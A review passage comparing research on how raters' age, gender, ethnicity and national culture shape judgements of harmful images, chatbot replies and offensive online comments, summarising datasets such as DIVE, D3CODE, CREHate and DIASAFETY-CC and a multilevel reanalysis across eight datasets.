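DIVE has much better data on combinations of gender, age and ethnicity because Rastogi and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people for all 30. The age groups were Gen Z (18–27), millennials (28–43) and Gen X (44 or over). The 1,000 images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. In DIVE, 450 images concern bias, 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent.

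The recruitment rules limit who these raters represent. Everyone had at least a technical or community college education. They had also agreed in advance to take part in studies with harmful content, so DIVE probably lacks the people most averse to such images. The ethnic categories are also broad, with "South Asian" including Southeast Asian people and "East Asian" including Middle Eastern people.

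When raters judged how harmful they themselves found an image, women gave a higher score than men with probability 0.55. This figure compares a woman's rating and a man's rating drawn at random from people of the same age group and ethnicity who judged images on the same topic. A probability of 0.5 would mean that neither tends to be higher. Black raters gave higher scores than White raters with probability 0.57, the largest gap between any two ethnic groups. The largest gap between age groups was much smaller. Gen Z gave higher scores than Gen X with probability 0.503.

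All of these differences were statistically significant, but a probability of 0.503 has no practical importance. The tests also didn't account for each rater's personal baseline, so the results are probably less certain than they appear. Saakyan and colleagues included those baselines in their model and still found that demographics improved predictions for DIVE, so the overall result doesn't depend on leaving them out.

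Age was the clearest single influence on ratings in the dataset of chatbot conversations, but it hardly affected average ratings in the dataset of images. On their own, gender and ethnicity clearly affected ratings of images but not of conversations. A developer therefore can't assume that the characteristic that matters most for one kind of item will matter most for another.

Age did affect how much people in the same ethnic group agreed with each other. The table gives the group association index, where values above 1 indicate a cohesive group, using the higher of each rater's two harm scores:

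| Ethnicity | All ages | 18–27 | 28–43 | 44 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.12 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 1.06 |
| White | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| East Asian | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Latinx | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| All ethnicities | – | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.97 |

In every ethnic group, the youngest raters were more cohesive than the oldest, but a study that recorded age without ethnicity would have missed how cohesive young Black raters were.

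Combining gender with ethnicity had a smaller effect. Women had an index of 1.04 overall, compared with 1.15 for South Asian women, 1.14 for White women and 1.12 for Black women. Combining gender with age made almost no difference. After correction for multiple testing, the only values in the whole analysis that remained significant were those for all Black raters, Black raters aged 18 to 27 and Black raters aged 28 to 43. The evidence that combinations matter is therefore strong for younger Black raters and suggestive for other groups.

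Rastogi and colleagues also simulated how these differences would affect labels. They repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, then counted the images that the group would usually label unsafe and everyone else would usually label safe. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, there were 24 to 28 such images each among the 450 concerning bias, or about 5% to 6%. In each of the three categories of harm, women would usually label unsafe 9 to 14 images that men would usually label safe. Most images would keep the same label whichever group rated them, but the exceptions were concentrated in the bias category, where a rater's background seems most likely to matter.

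A varied pool also found harms that trained raters had missed. Five people with training in safety policy had already judged each image for Adversarial Nibbler. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier version of the study by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), reports that about 25% of images were judged safe by most of the trained raters but unsafe by the varied pool. The disagreement was greatest over bias. This comparison can't show that demographics were responsible, because nobody recorded the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, and their training could also explain the difference. When experts and the majority disagreed in DICES-350, it was mostly the experts who objected to conversations that the majority considered safe.

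### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The demographic gaps in DIVE narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find an image. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man fell from 0.55 to 0.52. For Black and White raters it fell from 0.57 to 0.53, and for Gen Z and Gen X from 0.503 to 0.502. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, show how this happened:

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others | Increase |
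|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |

Men and White raters reported less harm to themselves but raised their scores more when they considered other people. They seem to have expected others to object to images that didn't bother them.

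The averages only partly support the idea that a developer could recruit a less varied pool and ask about harm to others. Men's average estimate of harm to others was higher than women's average rating of harm to themselves. But White raters' average estimate for others, 1.15, was below Black raters' average for themselves, 1.20. The question also doesn't specify who the "others" are, so raters may have imagined different people. Even matching averages wouldn't show that a group had identified the right images.

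Raters' comments may help explain these scores. Rastogi and colleagues found that White women often justified their ratings by citing possible effects on other people, and they warn that this could exaggerate the harm. The evidence is thin because only 8.4% of ratings came with comments, and the team used a language model to summarise them. Wang and colleagues interpret the higher scores for others more favourably, as a sign that people consider the vulnerability of whole communities when they judge safety.

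### Preferences between chatbots

The largest of these studies found that age divided people most, but it measured preferences between chatbots rather than harm. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for the HUMAINE project. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models, and then picked the better one or declared a tie. The team compared 28 models and estimated how preferences varied with age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

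For each demographic group, Petrova and colleagues ranked the models and measured how far each model's rank differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, the model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so a small change in preferences could move them several places.

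These results support the claim that a pool dominated by young people can misrepresent what everyone wants. They provide much less evidence about safety. One of the five questions asked which model was better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% on the question about the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely give people enough to judge safety. Participants mostly wanted information, whereas the people who wrote the DICES conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot.

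HUMAINE examined only three characteristics, which didn't include gender or education, and age was the most divisive of them. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one and so has a commercial interest in demands for more representative samples.

### Raters from one or two countries

The main limitation of this evidence is that the raters lived in only three countries. DICES-350 used people in the United States, DICES-990 added India, and DIVE and HUMAINE recruited only in the United States and Britain. These studies can show that young Black raters in two rich English-speaking countries have a distinctive view of generated images, but not whether young people in Brazil are stricter than their parents or women in Indonesia are stricter than men. The gender gap reversed between South Asian and East Asian raters, which is a reason not to assume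 that such differences hold in other countries.

Ethnic categories are also hard to apply across borders. "Black" can represent a shared experience of being in a minority in Britain or the United States, but it would distinguish hardly anyone in Lagos, where the ethnic divisions are different. Petrova and colleagues had to use different ethnic categories even for Britain and the United States.

A balanced pool of raters within one country may be enough for a product used only there. For products used elsewhere, the evidence from these datasets is mixed. When Saakyan and colleagues added cultural zones to a model that already included demographics, its predictions improved for DICES-990 but not for DIVE.

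## The view that national and regional background changes judgements of harm

People who live in the same country tend to know things that outsiders don't. In Britain, for example, "pikey" is a slur for Gypsies and Travellers, but many Australians have probably never heard it. People in a country also tend to share norms about sex, religion, drugs and how much rudeness to put up with. Supporters of this view therefore recruit raters by country.

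Most of the evidence for this view comes from ratings of posts and comments that people wrote. These ratings matter for language models because developers often check chatbot replies with tools made to detect offensive posts. But a chatbot's reply can be harmful in different ways from a stranger's insult. For example, people rating chatbot replies may have to decide whether a chatbot should give advice about steroids to someone with pneumonia, a question that doesn't come up when rating rude comments.

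### Offensive comments in 21 countries

D3CODE is the largest of these collections. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues reported how 4,309 people in 21 countries rated 4,554 English social media comments. The comments came from two public datasets that earlier raters had scored for toxicity. Half were comments on which those raters had probably disagreed, 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed moral sentiments.

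Each person rated 35 of the comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They also rated five harmless comments, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and Davani and colleagues removed anyone who found one of these offensive. Every comment received ratings from at least three people in each of eight regions.

The team loosely based the regions on United Nations groupings, not on the cultural zones of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They wanted at least 500 people per region, with no more than 60% men or 60% women, no more than 60% aged 18 to 30, and at least 15% aged 50 or over. They fell short on older people in Latin America (13%) and Sub-Saharan Africa (10%), and the regions still differed in age and gender:

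| Region | Countries | Raters | Men | Aged 18–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab Culture | Egypt, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 516 | 59% | 52% |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | India, Singapore | 554 | 56% | 43% |
| Latin America | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 549 | 49% | 55% |
| North America | Canada, United States | 551 | 40% | 48% |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 517 | 39% | 31% |
| Sinosphere | China, Japan, South Korea, Vietnam | 540 | 52% | 39% |
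| Sub-Saharan Africa | Ghana, Nigeria | 530 | 58% | 60% |
| Western Europe | Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 552 | 46% | 47% |

Raters in the Arab Culture region gave the highest average score, 1.19 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 4. Latin America came next with 1.13, and Sinosphere and Oceania had the lowest average, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The exceptions were Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Cultural Sphere, Western Europe and North America, and Sinosphere and Oceania.

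The differences are consistent but not large. The highest and lowest averages differ by 0.39 points, about a tenth of the scale, and the standard deviation within each of those regions is at least 1.19. Many ratings from Oceania were therefore higher than many from Arab Culture. Davani and colleagues found that individual differences accounted for far more of the variation than region or country did.

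Regional averages also hide differences between countries. India's average was above 1.2, but the region it shares with Singapore averaged less than Latin America's 1.13. Since India supplied four fifths of that region's raters, Singapore's average must have been much lower, probably below 0.9. Argentina and Brazil were also above 1.2, so Mexico must have lowered the Latin American average. A developer who recruited only in Brazil to represent Latin America would get stricter ratings than one who recruited only in Mexico.

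### Agreement within regions

Two regions can have the same average and still object to different comments. To examine this, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, the paper that accompanies the dataset, calculated the group association index for each region:

| Region | Agreement within the region | Group association index |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 1.31 |
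| Western Europe | 0.14 | 1.22 |
| Arab Culture | 0.13 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| Indian Cultural Sphere | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Only the three highest index values remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They support the idea that people in a region share a view of what is offensive, but even in those regions, agreement was only slightly better than chance. This is probably partly because the team deliberately included many divisive comments. Comments that mentioned social groups caused the most disagreement, more than those chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

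Oceania and Sinosphere had the same average rating, but of the two, only Oceania's raters agreed with each other more than with outsiders. North America and Western Europe also had similar averages, but they differed on some of the most divisive comments. One of these blamed feminism for the existence of transgender students. A majority found it offensive in North America, Oceania, Latin America and Arab Culture, but not in Western Europe or the other three regions. Each region's majority could be two raters out of three, so three different raters might have reversed that region's result.

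Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. This is surprising, because most of the raters in North America and Oceania live in mainly English-speaking countries. Perhaps raters in all three regions were more willing to admit confusion. If so, some of the ratings from other regions may come from people who had misunderstood the comment, and a misunderstanding could look like a cultural difference.

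Davani and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic language. The scores correlated most strongly with the majority votes of Latin America and Arab Culture, and least with those of Sinosphere and Oceania. Toxicity and offensiveness differ slightly, so the scores could never have matched the votes exactly, but the comparison shows that an automated filter can fit some regions' judgements better than others'.

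### Why the controls leave the question open

The regional differences might have come from the different mix of people in each region. Oceania, for instance, had half as large a share of young raters as Sub-Saharan Africa, and younger people were stricter about the chatbot conversations in DICES. Davani and colleagues tested this with a multilevel model and an F statistic, which would be about 1 if region had no effect:

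| Control in the model | F statistic for region |
|---|---|
| None | 31.48 |
| Age | 28.95 |
| Gender | 32.24 |
| Socio-economic status | 32.42 |

The regional effect remained highly significant in every case (p < 0.001). However, as Saakyan and colleagues point out, the team controlled for the three characteristics one at a time. Suppose that people in one region rate comments 0.30 points higher than people in another, and that they are also younger and poorer. If age accounts for 0.15 points of that gap and wealth for the other 0.15, controlling for either one alone would still leave a gap of 0.15. Each test would seem to show that region matters, but controlling for both at once would leave no gap.

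Age and the other two controls together probably don't explain the regional differences in D3CODE. Controlling for age reduced the F statistic by only 8%, and controlling for the other two slightly increased it.

A bigger problem is that D3CODE records where raters live but not their ethnicity, so it can't show whether people of Chinese descent in Canada rate like other Canadians or like people in China.

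The raters also weren't typical of their countries. They had to say they read and wrote English well, a requirement that probably selects for education much more in Egypt or Vietnam than in New Zealand. Davani and colleagues accept that the pool doesn't represent each region's population. They wanted to imitate the usual practice of paying people around the world to rate English text, and the selection is realistic for that purpose.

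### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

Language is less of a problem when all the raters come from countries where English is widely spoken. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, for which 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether online posts were hate speech. Of the 1,580 posts, 980 came from an existing, mostly North American collection. The other 600 were Reddit and YouTube comments, 150 from each country except the United States. The team found these comments by searching for groups and slurs that local people had suggested. Five people in each country judged every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

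The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country's label differed from the other four. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

As a baseline for these figures, Lee and colleagues estimated how often any two groups of five people would disagree. They ignored nationality and repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels from the 25 for each post. The majorities of these mixed groups agreed on about 81% of posts, only two percentage points more than the average pair of countries, so most of the disagreement between countries would have occurred without any national differences. Nationality made a clearer difference for some pairs. Singapore and South Africa, for example, agreed seven points less often than the mixed groups.

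Lee and colleagues calculated that a gap as large as seven points would almost never arise by chance, but their method makes the result look more certain than it is because they shuffled individual labels rather than people. Singapore had only 103 raters, who must have judged about 77 posts each, so a few unusually lenient or strict raters could have affected the country's labels on hundreds of posts. Shuffling the labels breaks up each person's consistent habits, which makes the mixed groups more alike than groups of real people would be.

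The five pools also differed in other ways:

| Country | Largest ethnic group | Aged 20–29 | Recruited through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 68% White | 52% | Prolific |
| Britain | 89% White | 28% | Prolific |
| Singapore | 100% Asian | 60% | Tictag |
| South Africa | 77% Black | 73% | Prolific |
| United States | 87% White | 3% | Amazon Mechanical Turk |

Hardly any of the American raters were in their twenties, whereas nearly three quarters of the South Africans were. These averages cannot show whether Singaporeans and South Africans disagreed because of nationality, ethnicity or how each platform recruits. Lee and colleagues compared groups on each characteristic separately and found significant differences by country, ethnicity, gender and education.

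They also compared the countries' agreement with an index of cultural distance based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who measured national cultures using a survey of IBM employees. Pairs of countries further apart on the index tended to agree less, with a correlation of −0.66. But all four pairs that included Singapore had distances above 2, and all the others were below 0.5, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between Singapore and the other countries. Of the other four countries, South Africa was closest to Singapore on the index but agreed with it least.

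The posts are better evidence that local knowledge matters. Countries agreed less often on the locally collected comments (76%) than on the mostly North American posts (80%). Majorities in every country except Australia judged a comment containing "pikey" to be hate speech. South Africa was the only country that accepted a joke about planting trees in Harlem, which readers can recognise as racist only if they know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood.

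To look for other causes, two members of the team read 400 of the 692 posts on which countries disagreed. They attributed the disagreement most often to sarcasm, followed by raters' opinions on divisive topics. Nobody had asked the raters for their reasons, so these are informed guesses. The instructions may also have widened the national differences, because they told raters to consider how others of their nationality would judge the post. A tolerant rater might have called a post hateful because they expected their compatriots to object.

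### Which harms people consider worst

Comparing how strictly countries judge harm can't show which problems people in each country would want a developer to deal with first. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* by asking 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about descriptions of harmful content. They translated the survey into a main language of each country.

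The survey covered 66 types of harm, and each person answered questions about a random 33. One question asked them to imagine a Facebook post that called people from a certain country insects. They said how much they would fine the person who posted it, how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, and how upsetting it was on a five-point scale. The amounts of money had no upper limit, and one participant proposed a fine of 10¹⁷ dollars, so the team capped the largest answers. The team then put each person's answers on a common scale and used the averages to rank the harms in every country.

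Open-ended amounts showed larger differences between types of content than the five-point scale did. In the United States, the average amount for images of child exploitation was almost 15 times that for clickbait, but the images' score on the five-point scale was less than twice as high. Because the team adjusted for how large each person's amounts were, the results show which content people in a country consider worse, not whether one country is stricter than another.

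No two countries produced the same ranking. Correlations between countries' rankings went from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines, where 1 would mean an identical order. Jiang and colleagues grouped Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, and Vietnam with Indonesia, and left Egypt and Turkey ungrouped. But the groups aren't very distinct. The Philippines correlated more strongly with the United States (0.84) than Vietnam did with Indonesia (0.81), although only the second pair shares a group.

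The table gives the middle rank of several categories of harm in the countries that placed them highest and lowest, with 1 as the most severe and 66 as the least:

| Category | Most severe in | Least severe in |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
| Violence | United States (23) | Philippines (46) |
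| Sexual content | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Regulated goods, such as marijuana | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Platform abuse and spam | Indonesia and Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt and Turkey (61.5) |

Countries agreed most about the harms at the top and bottom of the list. Child exploitation ranked among the worst almost everywhere, and clickbait came last or second to last in all eight countries. Countries disagreed much more about the middle of the list. The rankings of the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury each varied by 45 places between countries, and that of the sale of marijuana varied by 43. For 18 of the 66 types of harm, rankings differed by at least 33 places, half the length of the list.

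Small differences in rank mean little, because neighbouring harms differed in severity by only about 1.5% to 3%, and each average came from roughly 100 people. But a difference of 45 places corresponds to about a two- to fourfold difference in severity, depending on the country, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that used one country's priorities everywhere would probably judge the most and least severe harms correctly but misjudge many in between.

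Jiang and colleagues recorded age, gender and education but compared the countries without adjusting for them. They offered no cultural explanations because they had no evidence of why the rankings differed and feared encouraging stereotypes. They took their list of harms from the rules of mostly American social media platforms, so the list may leave out harms that matter elsewhere.

### Chatbot replies rated in Nigeria and India

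*DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) is the study closest to language model safety, and also the smallest. Three people from Nigeria and three from India judged 1,095 short conversations, each consisting of a user's message and a chatbot's reply, and wrote a brief reason for each judgement. The conversations came from DiaSafety, an English dataset whose original labels the team attributes to Western raters.

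They were much stricter. The original labels marked 46% of the replies unsafe, compared with 88% under the new ones:

| Type of problem | Conversations | Unsafe, original labels | Unsafe, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice best left to professionals | 259 | 36% | 81% |
| Agreeing with toxic remarks | 294 | 49% | 80% |
| Ignoring risks | 193 | 49% | 89% |
| Biased opinions | 221 | 44% | 99% |
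| Offending the user | 128 | 55% | 96% |

Two details of the labelling complicate this comparison. Automatic classifiers produced the original labels for the first two types of problem, which made up about half the conversations, and people had checked only 200 samples. A new label was "unsafe" if three of the six raters chose it, so ties counted as unsafe. The classifiers can't explain the whole difference, though, because the share of unsafe replies rose from 49% to 95% in the three types that people had originally labelled.

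The raters' reasons suggest that they expected more of the chatbot. They tended to object to medical suggestions even when the chatbot admitted uncertainty, as it did at the start of its reply about steroids. They also objected when a chatbot politely ignored a user's swearing or prejudice, because they took its silence as agreement. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures value confronting bad behaviour more than responding tactfully. The raters' training could be another reason, since they attended individual sessions on guidelines that required them to mark agreement with toxic messages as unsafe.

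All six raters and the original label agreed on only 32.6% of the conversations. This is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it may seem, because unanimity among seven labels is difficult to achieve. Even if each label independently had a 90% chance of being the most common answer, all seven would match less than half the time. Much of the disagreement was also within countries. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.42 among the Indians, 0.19 among the Nigerians and 0.32 among all six, so the Nigerians agreed less with each other than the whole group did.

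The majority labels from Nigeria and India were more similar to each other (correlation 0.50) than to the original labels (0.33 for Nigeria and 0.22 for India). This could reflect a difference between Western and non-Western raters, but it could also reflect different training and procedures in the two rounds of labelling. A new group of Western raters given the same training as the Nigerian and Indian raters could have helped to separate these explanations.

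Three people are far too few to represent a country, especially one as large as Nigeria or India. Suppose one person in five in every country is very strict. Any three volunteers would then have about a 10% chance of including at least two strict people, who could together decide all of that country's majority labels. Having the same three people rate more conversations wouldn't reduce that risk. The six volunteers were also unpaid and aged between 18 and 41, and all had university degrees. Four were living outside their country of birth.

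## The test of culture beyond demographics across eight datasets

None of the studies that compared countries controlled for age, gender and ethnicity together. Saakyan and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings in eight datasets to test whether adding a rater's culture improved a multilevel model that already included demographics. It did in six of the eight, which is the most direct evidence so far that culture helps explain ratings beyond demographics. But the six results vary a lot in quality, and some of the weakest come from the two datasets about chatbot conversations.

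### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Saakyan and colleagues inferred each rater's culture from where the rater's country falls on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map uses data from the World Values Survey, in which people around the world answer the same questions about religion, politics, and economic and social life.

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. In traditional societies, religion and family ties matter a great deal, people defer to authority and take pride in their nation, and most disapprove of divorce, abortion and euthanasia. Secular societies have the opposite preferences. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression. Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and little tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values include support for environmental protection, gender equality, tolerance of foreigners and gay people,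 and a say in political decisions. These values might affect safety ratings. For example, people in a traditional society would probably object more often to the joke about the drunken priest.

A country's position depends on the average answers of the people surveyed there. Inglehart and Welzel analysed ten indicators, and the two axes accounted for more than 70% of the differences between countries. That figure is based on national averages, so it doesn't measure how much people within a country differ from each other.

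Countries' positions on the map also change over time. The World Values Survey reports that populations become more secular and more self-expressive as they grow richer and better educated. A rater who left South Korea in 1985 therefore gets the position of a country that has changed a lot since they left. The survey's organisers call the general trend an "emancipatory moral progression". Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the map can stigmatise developing countries, and wording like this may be one reason for it.

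The cultural zones reflect countries' religious, economic and historical backgrounds and their values. Eight zones appear in the safety datasets: English-Speaking, Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, Confucian, Latin America, African-Islamic, and West & South Asia. The names are only a rough guide, since the Philippines is in the Latin America zone and South Africa is in West & South Asia.

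Value quadrants are coarser. Saakyan and colleagues split the map at zero on both axes, which produces four groups:

| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | Quadrant II, such as Singapore | Quadrant I, such as the United States |
| Traditional | Quadrant III, such as India | Quadrant IV, such as South Africa |

They used zones for the main regressions and quadrants mostly for a later analysis of individual items, which needed more raters per group.

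Each rater's zone depends on a single country. Where a dataset recorded several, the team preferred the country of birth or longest residence to the country of current residence, because recent immigrants may not have adopted local norms. They also preferred country of birth to nationality, because people with two passports may report whichever gets them better-paid work on a rating platform. The team excluded raters whose country had no zone. The map covers 111 countries and societies, according to the science news service idw, but this rule still removed DIVE raters born in Sri Lanka, Nepal and Sudan, and D3CODE raters in the United Arab Emirates.

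### What went into the regressions

The table shows the data that Saakyan and colleagues analysed after removing "unsure" answers and raters without a zone, except that the country counts are from before those exclusions.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Items | Ratings | Country that sets the zone | Demographics in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images with prompts | 593 | 1,000 | 28,632 | Birth (50 countries) | Age, gender, ethnicity |
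| CulturalFrames | Generated images, for stereotypes | 379 | 3,577 | 9,922 | Birth (10) | Age, gender |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,279 | 7,014 | 7,014 | Birth (69) | Age, gender, ethnicity |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 306 | 15,000 | Residence (2) | Age, gender, ethnicity |
| NLPositionality | Text, for hate speech | 502 | 299 | 5,799 | Longest residence (16) | Age, gender, ethnicity |
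| D3CODE | Online comments, for offensiveness | 4,075 | About 4,600 | 139,184 | Residence (21) | Age, gender |
| CREHate | Online posts, for hate speech | 1,037 | 1,580 | 38,727 | Nationality (5) | Age, gender, ethnicity |
| Severity | Harmful topics, for how upsetting they are | 1,416 | 66 | 48,860 | Residence (8) | Age, gender, ethnicity |

DICES-990 has only 306 items here because the model adjusts for how harmful experts considered each conversation, and experts had judged only that many.

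Education doesn't appear in the last column, although five of the datasets recorded it. The model also omits D3CODE's measure of socio-economic status. If the raters in one country were much better educated than those in another, any effect of their education would count as an effect of culture. Socio-economic status probably matters little in D3CODE, because the regional differences remained intact when an earlier analysis controlled for it, but nobody has run the same check on the other datasets.

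For PRISM, one of the eight datasets, people born in 69 countries talked to 21 language models. Some conversations had no set subject, some were about the participant's values, and others were about a controversial issue. Participants scored the safety of their own conversations on a scale of about 100 points, which Saakyan and colleagues reversed so that higher scores meant more harm. Conversations about controversial issues scored about 6 points higher than those with no set subject, so what people chose to talk about could easily affect a comparison between countries.

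CulturalFrames used four image generators to make pictures of greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in different cultures. It used the World Values Survey to decide where to recruit. About three people from the relevant culture judged each picture, and the measure of harm is whether they found it stereotypical. A picture can be stereotypical without being unsafe, so this measure is not a close substitute for a safety rating.

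NLPositionality asked people whether short texts were hate speech. One zone contains 97% of its raters, and the other five have only about 15 people between them. The data also identify sessions rather than people, so anyone who took part twice may count as two raters. A test of culture on these data therefore had little chance of finding an effect.

### Results for each dataset

Saakyan and colleagues first compared models containing either demographics or cultural zones with a baseline that had neither. They then made the most important comparison, between the model with demographics and the same model with zones added. A negative change in AIC indicates a better model.

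| Dataset | AIC change, demographics alone | AIC change, culture alone | AIC change, culture added to demographics | p-value for the addition | Further change in rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | −25.96 | −195.93 | −179.88 | < 0.001 | −4.82% |
| CulturalFrames | +0.96 | −41.62 | −41.19 | < 0.001 | −18.51% |
| Severity | −6.85 | −41.68 | −40.95 | < 0.001 | −3.20% |
| DICES-990 | −11.13 | −6.23 | −5.86 | 0.005 | −6.53% |
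| CREHate | −15.63 | +0.38 | −5.12 | 0.008 | −1.12% |
| PRISM | −16.71 | −7.26 | −3.97 | 0.012 | −1.11% |
| NLPositionality | +5.50 | +4.37 | +3.62 | 0.271 | −2.11% |
| DIVE | −45.11 | −7.52 | +8.35 | 0.581 | +0.27% |

Culture improved the fit in six of the eight datasets when it was the only group variable, and in six, though not the same six, when the model already had demographics. In DIVE, culture improved the fit on its own but not when added to demographics, perhaps because ethnicity and birthplace overlap so much among its raters. In CREHate, it helped only after the model included demographics.

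The odd-looking CREHate result comes from how the map groups countries. Singapore and South Africa share a zone, while Australia, Britain and the United States are in the English-Speaking zone. Singaporean raters were stricter than the English-Speaking ones but South African raters weren't, so the gap between the two zones was only 0.08 in the log-odds of calling a post hate speech. Adding ethnicity to the model partly separated Singapore from South Africa, because all the Singaporean raters were Asian and 77% of the South Africans were Black, and the estimated gap between the zones rose to 0.25. Quadrants put Singapore and South Africa in different groups, and when culture was measured this way, it improved the CREHate model even without demographics (an AIC change of −8.08).

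D3CODE's AIC improvement is about 31 times that of DICES-990, but D3CODE also has 34 times as many raters. Culture accounted for a larger share of rater variance in DICES-990 than in D3CODE.

The next table shows the direction of the differences. It lists how much more harmful people in each zone rated items than people in the English-Speaking zone did, after adjustment for demographics. D3CODE and Severity use five-point scales, and PRISM uses one with about 100 points.

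| Zone | D3CODE | Severity | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | +0.30 | +0.38 | +2.9 (uncertain) |
| Latin America | +0.29 | +0.45 | +4.7 |
| West & South Asia | +0.16 | +0.33 | +1.1 (uncertain) |
| Protestant Europe | +0.16 | – | +4.3 |
| Catholic Europe | – | – | +0.4 (uncertain) |
| Orthodox Europe | – | – | +2.1 (uncertain) |
| Confucian | −0.18 | – | +8.5 |

"Uncertain" marks estimates whose 95% interval includes zero. Raters in the Latin America zone were stricter than English-Speaking raters in all three datasets. Confucian raters were the most lenient about online comments but the strictest about their own chatbot conversations. They were also more likely than English-Speaking raters to find CulturalFrames' pictures stereotypical. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction for a zone's strictness on one kind of item will work on another.

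### Whether demographics work the same way everywhere

When Saakyan and colleagues added interactions between zones and demographics, the fit improved only in D3CODE, where the AIC fell by a further 94.91. Adding each zone's interaction to the basic effect of gender or age gives the gaps there:

| Zone | Women minus men | Aged 50 or over minus aged 18–30 |
|---|---|---|
| English-Speaking | +0.26 | −0.11 |
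| Protestant Europe | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Latin America | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| African-Islamic | −0.05 | +0.33 |
| West & South Asia | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Confucian | −0.28 | −0.34 |

Women found the comments more offensive than men did in the English-Speaking zone, and less offensive by about the same amount in the Confucian zone. The gender gap was only 0.07 points in the model without interactions because these opposite effects mostly cancelled out. Older raters were stricter than young ones in the African-Islamic zone and more lenient in the Confucian zone, although the second estimate is less certain. Using the gender gap measured in Canada to adjust ratings from Japan would probably make them worse. The gender gap in the Confucian zone fits the one that Homan and colleagues found among their few East Asian raters in DICES.

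Saakyan and colleagues suggest that the interactions appeared only in D3CODE because it has the most ratings and is the only dataset whose recruiters balanced age and gender within each culture. The balance was loose, but the point about size is convincing because PRISM and DICES-990 have far fewer raters and their p-values were still close to 0.05 (0.064 and 0.059). Gender and age may well have different effects across cultures in those datasets too.

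### Ethnicity where the gains are largest

D3CODE, CulturalFrames and Severity had by far the largest AIC improvements, but they also have the poorest information about ethnicity. D3CODE and CulturalFrames didn't record ethnicity, so for them "beyond demographics" means only beyond age and gender. Severity used American ethnic categories in all eight countries. Raters in the African-Islamic, Latin America and West & South Asia zones selected "American Indian or Alaska Native", and some of them may have been Indians who misread the label. In the five datasets with more usable ethnic categories, AIC improved by at most 5.86.

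One explanation is that some of the apparent effect of culture in the first three datasets may come from ethnicity. Another is that their creators deliberately recruited across very different countries, where culture should matter more. The existing data can't distinguish between these explanations, and better records might not either for countries where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group.

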